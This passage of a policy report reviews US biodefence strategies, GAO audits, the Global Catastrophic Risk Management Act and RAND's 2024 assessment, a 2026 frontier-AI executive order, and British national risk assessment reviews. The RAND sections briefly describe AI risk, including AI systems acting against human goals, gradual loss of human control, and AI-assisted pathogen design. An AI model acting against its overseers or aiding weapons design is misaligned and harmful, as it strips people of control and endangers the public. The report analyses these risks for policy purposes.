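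The pandemic led to a second audit. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 joint exercises that agencies held between 2009 and 2019 to practise for biological incidents, including anthrax attacks and influenza pandemics. The auditors read a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real incidents. They found that agencies did not routinely study the results together, so the same weaknesses could recur without anyone asking why. Agencies also had no shared process for deciding which capabilities most needed practice.

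The GAO made 16 recommendations, the same four to each of four departments. Each department was to define the capabilities the country needed, set priorities for exercises, report results consistently, and look for the root causes of repeated failures. The departments generally agreed, but after reading their comments the GAO changed the wording so that each secretary would work through the Steering Committee, which existed to coordinate the departments. The 2022 strategy ended the committee, and the GAO closed all 16 recommendations as no longer valid.

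Of the 20 recommendations in the two audits, the government implemented one and the rest lapsed. The GAO explained that the two bodies no longer existed, that nobody had inherited their responsibilities, and that the departments no longer had the authority to act because the White House now led the work. It did not say that the problems had gone away. Recommendations addressed to a committee can lapse when the committee is dissolved. The GAO was more successful in carrying its cyber recommendations over from one strategy to the next, perhaps because it had addressed them to White House officials.

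### What changed in 2022

The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) kept the five goals and broad scope. Much of the new material is clearly a response to Covid-19. The plan sets targets for tests, vaccines, drugs and protective equipment, and calls for better contact tracing, wastewater monitoring and efforts to counter false health information. One target is to have enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a potentially significant incident.

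Some changes also address problems the audit found, whether or not they were meant to. The plan names lead and supporting agencies for each action, whereas the GAO had found that roles were unsettled. A new presidential memorandum put the national security adviser in charge of oversight, according to HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*. This moved leadership from the health secretary, who could not give orders to the defence secretary, to an official who works for the president. The health department told the GAO that the new way of collecting data would also need fewer resources.

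The GAO does not deserve all the credit for these changes. The 2022 strategy cites Covid-19 throughout and does not mention the GAO, and the pandemic had overwhelmed the health department, which was reason enough to move control to the White House. *Biodefense* (2022), GAO testimony given eight months before the rewrite, also drew on the pandemic, citing inconsistent federal guidance and poor information about the contents of the national stockpile.

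The plan did not resolve the audit's other complaints. It calls on states, companies and foreign governments to help, but lists only federal bodies as leads and supporters. It contains no method for weighing one agency's gap against another's. National Security Council staff would track progress "internally", so outsiders would have to guess how it was going.

Funding also remained uncertain. The Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022), but the plan itself committed no money. Agencies were to carry it out with their existing resources and whatever Congress chose to provide.

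### Accidents, attacks and engineered pathogens

Both strategies cover accidental and deliberate release as well as natural disease, so their scope is broad enough to include engineered pathogens. The 2018 strategy referred to supporting responsible biomedical innovation. The 2022 strategy describes the risks at some length, warning that laboratory accidents may be becoming more likely as more laboratories do high-risk research without proper oversight, and that advances in biotechnology, including synthetic biology, are making biological weapons easier to develop and use. Its definition of a biological hazard explicitly includes bioengineered agents.

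The plan also commits agencies to improving synthesis screening (the screening of orders for DNA and related products) and the systems for identifying and reporting suspicious orders. The table lists this commitment alongside some of the plan's others.

| Promise in the 2022 plan | Who leads | Number or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a newly identified pathogen | National Security Council and White House science office | Ready to deploy within 30 days |
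| Vaccine for the US population | National Security Council and White House science office | Enough doses within 130 days |
| New antiviral drugs | National Security Council and White House science office | At least two approved within five years |
| Fewer diseases passing from animals to people | Different agencies for different actions | None |
| Review of laboratory safety policy | National Security Council and White House science office | None |
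| Screening of DNA orders | Agriculture, Commerce, Health, the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House science office | None |

The promise to reduce natural spread from animals has no numerical target either, so the missing targets don't show that the White House took engineered outbreaks less seriously than natural ones. Most of the targets are for products that a government can buy or develop after an outbreak has begun, and few of the measures to prevent one have any. Faster tests and vaccines would help whatever the origin of the disease, which is the best argument for a strategy that covers all origins together. They would help less against a pathogen designed to defeat them, and not at all in the months before they were ready.

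The strategy and its plan give screening part of what the first section called coverage. The strategy names the threat, and the plan has the Department of Homeland Security continue assessing the risk of biological attack. But five bodies share the lead on screening, so Congress would not know which to hold responsible if nothing happened. There is also no dedicated money, and no test like the fake orders that inspectors placed in the invented country. The GAO's 2020 recommendations would have helped with the first two faults, because they called for clear responsibility and planned resources, but they did not call for checks on whether sellers catch dangerous orders.

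The 2022 strategy does not mention AI. It came out six weeks before ChatGPT, when few governments had much to say about AI and biology. But biologists already widely used AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and the strategy assumed that biotechnology would advance at an ever-increasing rate. A strategy based on that assumption needs some way to add a new technology between editions. The 2018 memorandum had told agencies to review the strategy every two years, but the rewrite came after four.

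AI entered American biosecurity policy separately from the biodefence strategy, through President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. In it, he told the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which the office published in 2024. Under the framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy these materials only from sellers that screened orders. The framework was far more specific than the line in the biodefence plan.

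### The biotechnology commission and the 2025 order

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reported in April 2025. Its report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, was mainly about the risk of the United States falling behind China, whereas the biodefence strategy focused more on misuse. But it also described the familiar problem that many agencies deal with biotechnology and nobody coordinates them. It proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President and at least $15 billion of spending over five years. An office built to speed up the industry would face the same conflict of interest that any ministry faces with dual-use technology.

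On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It mainly targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The order ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

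The order also directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework within 90 days and to make the screening verifiable. That would be an improvement, because a seller's promise to screen is hard to rely on if nobody can check it. But the government would still enforce screening mainly through federal funding, which doesn't affect buyers who use private money. For research without federal support, the order called for a strategy within 180 days, including proposals for new laws if existing powers were too weak.

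The penalties give this order more force than any prevention measure in the 2022 plan. But the order came from a president's concern about risky research, and the GAO had not called for it in its biodefence recommendations.

### Where the strategy stands in 2026

It is unclear how closely the second Trump administration follows the 2022 strategy. In May 2025, the director of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also told her commissioners of "uncertainty and apprehension about the fate of federal biodefense programs" while biological threats were increasing (George, 2025, *The State of U.S. Biodefense*).

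The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had published its last full review, the *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), a year earlier. In it, the commission thanked officials and legislators for adopting many of its previous recommendations in laws, executive orders and presidential directives. This suggests a better record than the GAO's, though the commission was describing its own influence. A companion volume, the commission's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024), supplied questions for legislators to put to officials. One was what makes it hard to align federal departments into a unified biodefence effort, a question that had taken up much of the GAO's 2020 report. Another was how to support the White House pandemic office that Congress had required in 2022, which was one more body with a claim to lead.

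The GAO was already reviewing the 2022 strategy and its new structure when it closed its old recommendations, in or after February 2024. It does not seem to have published the result. It has since reported more narrowly on monitoring emerging infectious diseases, after bringing together 18 experts in April and May 2025 to suggest improvements. Better monitoring would help detect engineered outbreaks as well as natural ones, but the study does not show whether the national strategy works.

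In autumn 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, started a working group on gaps in biodefence. Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, in *Protecting Americans from biological threats*, describe it as an effort to draw up a short list of urgent policies. In February 2026 the website The Republic of Agora (2026) published recommendations that are probably this group's work. One is to create a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council. The office would give Congress an integrated plan for biodefence investments and review the country's medical countermeasures every year.

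The proposed office would also have "budget integration authority" over federal biopreparedness programmes. In 2020 officials from four agencies had told the GAO that the Steering Committee lacked the authority to decide how agencies should allocate their resources. Six years later, after the strategy had been rewritten, there were still proposals to give someone this authority.

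## The US law that ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk

In December 2022, two months after the White House rewrote its biodefence strategy, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the government to conduct a much broader review, covering dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide, including those from technologies that have never caused such harm. The research organisation RAND produced the first assessment in 2024. The Act also requires emergency plans for catastrophes, but these do not seem to have appeared.

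### What the Act requires

The Act covers global catastrophic risk and existential risk, the potential for human extinction. The U.S. Code gives six examples: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and serious climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The last category doesn't name AI or engineering biology, but it is broad enough for both, and it includes accidents as well as deliberate misuse. This breadth turned out to be useful, since the Act became law less than a month after ChatGPT's release.

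The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment with senior officials from most of the government, including the White House, the health, defence, energy and state departments, NASA and the FBI. This makes sense because no single department is responsible for these threats.

The bill senators first introduced was more ambitious than the final Act. It made the president responsible for the assessment, with support from a committee of agencies. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the president would also have had to write a strategy that followed the committee's recommendations. The final Act gave the assessment and a narrower planning job to the homeland security secretary, with no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments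 and reports. That leaves the secretary with about as little power as the health secretary had under the 2018 biodefence strategy.

The assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It must also include these estimates for each of the most worrying threats, but only where an estimate is "reasonably feasible and credible". It must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and explain what limits the government's ability to assess it. The secretary must also give Congress a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. British officials, by contrast, leave out risks below a minimum likelihood.

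The first report was due within a year, and further reports are due every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but very long for AI.

### The emergency plans

Second, the Act requires the secretary to add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy to keep civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe, including basic necessities, cooperation with states and charities, public alerts, and agreements with allies for relief.

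Planners must assume that several layers of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that state and local governments are similarly impaired or barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting or otherwise unable to help much. Ordinary disaster plans rely on help from outside the affected area, but under these assumptions most sources of that help would be unavailable.

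They fit a nuclear war or a huge cyberattack better than a pandemic, in which the pipes and cables survive but the people who run them are ill. An annex would still be useful in many kinds of catastrophe, including some that nobody has thought of, but it deals only with what happens afterwards. In the invented country with the DNA firms, an annex would help feed people during the outbreak, but it would not make the firms check their orders.

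The Act also sets no deadline for the annex, even though two later deadlines depend on it. According to the U.S. Code, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex's completion, and the secretary must then report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If nobody writes the annex, neither deadline takes effect, so no official will have missed one.

### RAND's assessment

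The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department. The legal deadline was 23 December 2023. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), an issue of RAND's policy newsletter, announced the finished work on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary published two weeks later, credited the assessment to the department. But RAND's report carries a disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so the department does not have to defend them.

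*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing unclassified research on six threats. It replaced "emerging technologies" with AI and covered engineered pathogens in the chapter on pandemics. According to RAND's catalogue page, the report estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible".

Willis and colleagues' list of the tasks they took on omits an estimate of the total risk over 30 years and a comprehensive list of threats, both of which the Act requires. The Act allows officials to skip an estimate for a single threat when it isn't feasible, but makes no such exception for the total. It is unclear whether the department supplied the missing parts to Congress separately.

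The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk does not specify how much harm counts. The RAND team considered a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, taken from a paper submitted to the United Nations. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 would meet it. But cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and heart and circulatory diseases kill more than 20 million, without causing civilisation to collapse. The team therefore used the threshold alongside other measures and gave special attention to civilisation collapse, meaning a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death and economic decline.

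The assessment considered four kinds of consequence for each threat: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, such as health and control over one's surroundings. This breadth is important for AI because few people might die at first if AI systems gradually took over decisions that people could no longer reverse. A scale that counted only deaths would score that change near zero.

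The team also rated its confidence in what would follow a disaster. It had high confidence that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe, and medium confidence in its understanding of recovery from a catastrophe. It had low confidence in most of the other steps, such as how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation. It warned that low confidence does not mean low probability. An official could easily confuse the two and give the least understood threat the lowest priority.

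The table condenses what Willis and colleagues concluded about each threat.

| Threat | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 300 metres across: about once in 100,000 years; 3,000 metres: about once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear proof that they erupt; gaps in the record |
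| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: less than 1% | Rising | Robust temperature forecasts for the near term; weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Rising | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks; little for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
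| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The assessment is not quite consistent on AI. The AI chapter predicts that the risks will keep growing as systems become more capable and more common. The summary also lists AI among the rising threats, but adds that the uncertainty is too large to judge the size of the change with any confidence. Both statements can be true, but they don't answer the Act's question of whether AI risk will rise *significantly*.

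### Why asteroids have numbers and AI does not

Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can study the craters from past impacts. An asteroid's size is a good guide to the damage it would do. Human decisions do not affect how often asteroids head for Earth, so the past rate is a fair guide to the next 30 years. Much the same is true of supervolcanoes, although their geological record has more gaps.

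A supereruption has a 1 in 15,000 chance of happening each year, or about 0.2% over the Act's 30-year horizon. For a 300-metre asteroid, which could devastate an area the size of a country, the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.03% over 30 years. The eruption is nearly seven times as likely, and an official could use these figures to start comparing the value of monitoring volcanoes with that of tracking asteroids.

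The strength of the evidence on pandemics depends on their origin. Natural outbreaks have a long history, and the RAND team found strong evidence that they will become more common, although medical progress could make them less severe. The team found little evidence of any kind on pandemics that begin with an engineered pathogen. A single figure for all pandemics would therefore combine a historical rate with a guess, and readers could not tell how much of the total was guesswork.

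Estimates of nuclear risk differ widely. The RAND report reproduces figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. The specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and the superforecasters at 0.83%. For human extinction through nuclear war by 2100, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%, a more than sevenfold difference. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and their direct effects are well understood. The disagreement is mostly about what leaders will do, so more research on the physics would not resolve it.

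AI has not caused a global catastrophe, and specialists do not agree on how one would unfold. It also has no destructive force of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb. Willis and colleagues therefore describe it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, in one of two ways. People who want to cause a catastrophe could use it, for example by using a drug-discovery system to design chemical weapons or new pathogens. Or AI systems that influence critical services could act against human goals, because their designers specified the task badly, because the systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, or because nobody notices their errors in time.

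This description is sensible, but it makes AI harder to place in a list of separate threats. If someone used an AI model to design a virus, the outbreak would belong in both the AI and pandemic chapters. Adding the two risks together would count the outbreak twice, while leaving it out of one chapter would understate that threat. As with any dual-use technology, a planner also has to weigh AI's benefits.

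The team's refusal to invent a probability for AI is defensible, because people would soon quote an unsupported figure in speeches as if it were a measurement. But somebody must still decide how much money and attention each threat gets, and describing a risk as "deeply uncertain" is compatible with spending nothing or a great deal.

The recommendations only partly fill this gap. The team advised governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and to develop plans for threats once the assessments rest on adequate evidence. On its own, the second recommendation would delay planning for threats that have no history. But the team also advised governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which would counter that delay.

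The report suggests ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Governments and companies could keep people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitor systems in use, and keep the ability to modify or withdraw them. They could also pause development until safety protocols exist. But under response and recovery, the entry for AI is "not applicable", because the possible outcomes are too uncertain. The Act's annexes are meant to cover response and recovery, so officials who wrote them from this assessment would have specific advice on stockpiling food for a nuclear war and evacuating people from around a volcano, but none on AI.

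### What followed the assessment

The annexes do not seem to be public, if they exist. There is no public sign of the exercise or of the report to Congress that should come after them. The duty remains in force. PRIA's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, a page on a website that tracks federal rules, still listed it in September 2026. The Act set no date for the annexes, so the department can reasonably deny that it is late.

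No one seems to have updated the assessment, and the next one is due around the end of 2033. The AI chapter discusses models such as GPT-4 and PaLM, and one of its examples of AI-made misinformation comes from Argentina's 2023 election. The GAO's study of AI and cybersecurity found that by 2026 attackers had begun to use AI agents for several stages of an attack. The chapter's general account of how AI makes other dangers worse remains sound, but its statement that little empirical evidence exists needs checking again. Officials could do this at any time, because ten years is the longest interval the Act allows, but the Act doesn't require them to do it when the technology changes.

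### The 2025 order and the missing register

In March 2025, the second Trump administration began its own review of national risk by presidential order, with different priorities.

The order of 18 March moved responsibility for preparedness towards states and local governments. It also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, to be revised at least every four years, according to PRIA's *New Order Empowers States to Tackle Cyber Threats and Wildfires Efficiently*. The text published by the White House gave the national security adviser 240 days to produce a National Risk Register. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the director of the White House budget office would share this work. This was promising because the budget office can connect a list of risks with spending decisions, which the Act never does.

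The register was narrower than RAND's assessment from the start. It was meant to measure "risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users" (White House fact sheet, 2025). That description clearly covers a cyberattack on the power grid, but it covers an engineered virus only if nearly everyone counts as a user of infrastructure.

The strategy was due in mid-June 2025 and came out in June 2026. The register was due in mid-November 2025. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still described "implementation of a National Risk Register" as a future step. Officials may have written a register but not yet put it to use, but no public version seems to exist.

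The strategy's approach to risk is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Act. Congress required a list that includes very unlikely threats, whereas the White House wants to quantify risk from "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy does not mention the Act, RAND's assessment, pandemics, biological weapons or nuclear war. It mentions AI twice, first as an industry that the president is helping to build, and then as a technology that can make the country more resilient.

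There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a government that prepared for every disaster someone could describe would soon run out of money. The White House also wants to measure whether its investments reduce risk, which is close to the outcome measures the GAO has requested since 2004. And the document rejects preparing only for a repeat of the latest disaster.

The strategy contains no test for separating a speculative scenario from a realistic one that has not happened yet. If officials demand a credible numerical estimate, asteroid risk will qualify and AI risk will not, though few people would conclude that asteroids are the more urgent problem. British planners kept too closely to what seemed realistic, so their only pandemic-scale scenario was influenza, which turned out to be the wrong disease.

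The change also removes a safeguard. The White House wants to replace the "all-hazards" approach, in which governments build general abilities that help in any emergency, with spending on selected risks. General preparation is wasteful when planners know what is coming, but it gives some protection against unlisted threats. Without it, a government depends much more on having a good list of risks, and the US government has not published one.

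The strategy otherwise lacks detail. It states that the federal government should concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, which surely include a global catastrophe. But it assigns no tasks to named agencies, sets no deadlines and gives no costs, so it would do poorly on several of the GAO's six tests.

### The June 2026 order on frontier AI

On 2 June 2026, the same month as the resilience strategy, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the order directs agencies to strengthen federal cybersecurity, use AI tools more for defence, coordinate the repair of software flaws, and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. It also establishes voluntary checks on new models before release.

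The checks work in two stages. First, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Second, developers may give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The deadline for designing this arrangement was 1 August (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

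Developers can refuse, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point out that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence or permit. The firm still calls it a marked change from the president's largely hands-off approach. Ropes & Gray (2026) describe it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The president had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that technology executives had objected to that draft and that the final version was narrower.

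The main directives these firms list do not include a new national risk assessment. The government updated its policy on one AI danger, hacking, without publishing a revised view of how AI compares with other threats or which AI dangers matter most. The order's main provisions do not mention AI helping people make biological weapons or humans losing control of AI, two of the most serious possibilities in the subject RAND studied. Starting with hacking may still be right, because attacks were already happening and agencies knew how to test for them.

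The order's one advantage over the assessment is that its new tests should produce empirical evidence about AI risk, which RAND complained was scarce. In principle, the tests could show within weeks of a model's arrival whether it makes attackers more dangerous, which a report written every ten years cannot do. But the tests are classified, and the order does not appear to send the results to the people who would write the next assessment.

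### Whether a legal duty is worth having

Supporters of the Act can point to gaps in the government's other documents. The 2022 biodefence strategy did not mention AI. The 2026 resilience strategy mentioned it only as an opportunity, and the register that the president ordered was to cover infrastructure. Only the assessment required by law put AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war and asteroids in one public document, and made its authors explain how little they knew about some of them. The Act has also outlasted the administration that signed it. Unless Congress repeals it, the department must produce another report in the 2030s, even if officials and advisers then consider the subject far-fetched.

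Some critics think that attention to such remote dangers is harmful. The RAND report quotes several of them, including the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who argues that talk of hypothetical AI catastrophes draws money and legislation away from people whom AI systems already harm. This is a serious objection to a large programme but a weaker one to a single report every ten years, particularly as the RAND team looked for measures that would help with both present and future dangers.

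The stronger objection is that the report changed very little. Congress received it, or could at least read it, but no law requires any department to respond to it, change a plan or request funding. The European Union ties regional funds to having a risk assessment, which at least gives governments a reason to produce one. The US department faces no penalty for delivering its report late or leaving parts out.

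Congress could close some of these gaps with small changes. It could set a deadline for the annexes, which now have none, and ask the GAO to review them. It could also require the secretary to reply to each recommendation in the assessment, as agencies must do after a GAO audit. Deadlines alone would not be enough, since the first assessment was ten months late and the White House missed its deadline for the resilience strategy by a year. But with a deadline in place, an auditor could report that the annexes were late.

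The ten-year cycle would be harder to fix. A shorter one would make officials rewrite the supervolcano chapter needlessly. A better rule might be to revise the assessment of each threat when the evidence about it changes, much as the Royal Academy of Engineering proposed for Britain. The June 2026 order may have accidentally created a usable trigger for AI. Agencies must now decide when a model's hacking ability is high enough to warrant special treatment, and Congress could require a review of the AI chapter whenever a model reaches that level.

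## Britain's risk assessment method, reviewed by engineers and by the Covid inquiry

The American assessment of 2024 was a first attempt, whereas British officials had been assessing national risks since 2005. Even so, when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Britain's plans were for influenza. Engineers reviewed the assessment method in 2021, and a public inquiry reported in 2024 on how the country had prepared. The government has adopted much of the engineers' technical advice, but it still plans from one main scenario per risk and has refused to create the independent body that the inquiry's chair considered most important. Both reviews found habits that could make officials overlook an engineered pathogen, though neither review was about that threat.

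### How the 2019 assessment worked

The 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) contained more than 130 risks. *Building resilience* (2023), the public version of the Royal Academy of Engineering's review, explains how officials produced the assessment. An imaginary entry for an engineered virus shows how the steps worked.

Officials first consulted scientists, intelligence staff, industry and others about which risks to list. A risk qualified if it could plausibly occur within two years and do significant harm to Britain or its interests abroad. For an engineered virus to be included, someone therefore had to propose it and persuade colleagues that it might appear by 2021.

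Each risk then went to a lead department, which wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario. For the virus, the department had to choose one disease, one kind of release and one pattern of spread.

Officials then estimated the chance of that scenario occurring within a year. For accidents and natural hazards, the lead department used records, models and expert opinion. For malicious acts, officials weighed intent, capability and vulnerability. The resulting percentage put the risk in one of five bands.

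Officials scored each risk's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, the environment, security, essential services, the economy, international relations and public behaviour. They combined the seven scores into one. Independent experts reviewed the results, and officials plotted the risks on a grid of likelihood against impact. Departments and local planners used the grid to decide what to prepare for first.

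The top level of the impact scale covered disasters of very different sizes. In the public register of 2020, it began at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage, although the register described these figures as indications, not strict criteria. Of the 38 risks on the public grid, only pandemics and larger-scale attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons reached that level. By the end of 2023, Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. That is over 200 times the threshold, but a disaster that killed 1,100 people could have received the same score for deaths.

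A contagious engineered virus would have fitted both of those top entries, so the planners for each could have left it to the other.

### What the engineers examined

The Cabinet Office commissioned the review in January 2021, during the pandemic. The engineers consulted more than 130 people and organisations in government departments, other public bodies and local resilience forums (the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area). They also studied 17 examples of how others handle risk, in fields including insurance, chemical plants, nuclear power and weather forecasting, then tested their draft recommendations in workshops.

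This was a good way to find out whether people could use the NSRA. Some users said scoring such different risks was like "comparing apples and oranges", and local planners struggled to apply international and security risks to their own areas. It was less useful for checking whether the assessment was right. The published account describes no comparison of old scores with later events, and people cannot point out a missing threat they have never thought of.

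The review produced 13 recommendations, 12 for immediate use and one for a more radical redesign. From these the Royal Academy of Engineering drew seven principles for any organisation that manages risk:

- join up work on risk and resilience
- involve many people and communicate clearly
- focus on impact
- explore how risks depend on one another
- consider a range of scenarios
- use new data and measures
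- review each risk as often as it needs

### One scenario and one score

The engineers objected to giving so much weight to a single scenario, because different versions of an emergency can need different responses. The 2019 process seemed to assume that a country prepared for the worst case could also manage milder, more likely ones, which isn't always true. Extra hospital beds and mortuary space help when a disease spreads too fast to stop, but a slower disease might require thousands of contact tracers, which a plan for the faster one may not provide.

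Assessing a single scenario can also make a type of event look less likely than it is. Suppose officials can think of ten ways for a dangerous virus to escape from a laboratory, each with a 0.5% chance a year. Whichever one they choose as the scenario will fall in the 0.2 to 1% band. But if the ten are independent, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 4.9% (one minus 0.995 to the tenth power), near the top of the next band.

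The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that a detailed scenario may be almost certain not to happen in exactly that form. Planners want detail so they can work out how many beds or generators they need, but each added detail makes the scenario's probability less meaningful.

The engineers recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. This would be a lot of work, since three scenarios for each of 130 risks would make 390. They had also heard that local forums short of time or staff already struggled to keep up with changes. The published principles are more modest and call for multiple scenarios for high-level risks. That is probably the better rule, since a second scenario is more useful for a pandemic than for a familiar kind of industrial accident.

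Two of the case studies suggest ways to avoid false precision about attacks and events that have never happened. In the first, the consultancy KPMG assessed an insurer's exposure to cyberattacks. It used past events to model predictable threats and brainstorming to explore threats that were logical but had not yet occurred. For severe and unpredictable threats, it looked only at the impact and the response. The second is a colour-coded display of the risk of failure in oil and gas wells. It turns grey when there is too little data, which prompts staff to find out more.

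The public risk grid of 2020 did not show how strong the evidence for each entry was. An entry based on decades of flood records and one based on a few experts' opinions both appeared as a number in a box.

### Linked risks, time and outsiders

The 2019 method assessed risks one at a time, but emergencies often happen together. The engineers distinguished three kinds of link. One hazard can trigger another, as when heavy rain causes a landslide. It can also make another more likely without directly causing it. Two hazards can also coincide and do more harm together than they would separately. The engineers recommended a cross-government study to map these links.

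The accuracy of such maps depends on the data behind them. In one case study, modellers working for the National Infrastructure Commission tested what would happen if any single point in Britain's electricity or digital networks failed, whatever the cause. This approach is useful for new threats because analysts can study what an attack would break without first estimating how likely it is. But the modellers had little data on how the networks depended on one another, so in most cases they assumed that assets close together were connected.

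The two-year limit for including a risk also left little room for studying slow developments or building defences that take longer than two years. But the engineers saw a danger in longer periods too, because it can become unclear who has to act and when. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which manages tidal flooding around London over the rest of the century, deals with this by setting trigger points that prompt a decision or review. A similar trigger for engineered viruses might be the sale of a desktop machine that can print a dangerous virus's whole genome.

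The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted outside experts involved throughout the assessment, instead of mainly at the end. An expert who sees only the finished scores can correct a number but cannot easily add a missing scenario. Secrecy made this involvement harder by keeping out academics and some of the emergency responders who would have to use the plans. The engineers therefore asked the government to review how much of the NSRA needed to be classified. Much of the material on engineered pathogens may still need to be. Panels of outsiders with security clearance are a reasonable compromise, although they exclude experts who cannot or will not get clearance.

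### A grid without likelihood

The thirteenth recommendation was to test a grid that replaced likelihood with preparedness. Officials would first write several scenarios for a risk and work out the range of harm. They would separate consequences that many emergencies share, such as casualties and power cuts, from those specific to the risk. All departments would then jointly judge how ready the country was for the shared consequences, and the lead department would judge readiness for the rest. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. As preparations for a risk improved, the risk would move across the grid, so ministers could see whether their spending had achieved anything.

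This approach suits threats with no history. Assessors would probably place an engineered virus in the worst corner, and they would not have to invent a probability for it.

But the grid includes any risk with a likelihood above zero, which gives officials no obvious cutoff. A government cannot prepare for every virus that a biologist can describe. The engineers proposed choosing the actions that officials would regret least across many possible futures, with likelihood as a secondary consideration. This favours measures that are useful in most outbreaks, such as better disease monitoring, but helps less in deciding how much to spend on a measure that would work against only one.

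Preparedness scores can also be wrong. If the health department had filled in the new grid, it might have given itself credit for the SARS plan that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could not obtain. A preparedness score is much more useful if somebody has seen and tested the plan.

The engineers tried the new approach only on flooding, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency. Flooding has long historical records, experienced responders and obvious measures of success. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the grid would work for the threats where it is most needed. The Royal Academy of Engineering called its proposal a preliminary exploration and asked for a pilot.

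### What the 2022 and 2023 editions changed

Many of the recommendations took effect in the next NSRA, which the government completed in 2022, and in the public register based on it. Others followed later. The table shows the status of the main recommendations as of July 2026.

| What the engineers advised | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately | Left them out of the 2023 register and set up another process |
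| Write several scenarios for each risk | Told departments to do so, but kept one worst case as the benchmark |
| Map the links between risks | Added an analysis of linked risks to the NSRA in 2023, then built a digital version |
| Review each risk at its own pace | Replaced the two-yearly cycle with updates several times a year |
| Bring in more outside experts | Planned eight standing groups, of which five were working by June 2025 |
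| Reduce secrecy | Aligned the 2023 register with the classified NSRA |
| Test the grid of impact and preparedness | Promised a pilot by 2026 and started work on it; no result seems to be public |

The register became much more useful to outsiders in 2023. According to EPC Resilience, the website of Britain's Emergency Planning College, that year's edition set out 89 risks and was the first since the register began in 2008 to follow the structure and content of the NSRA.

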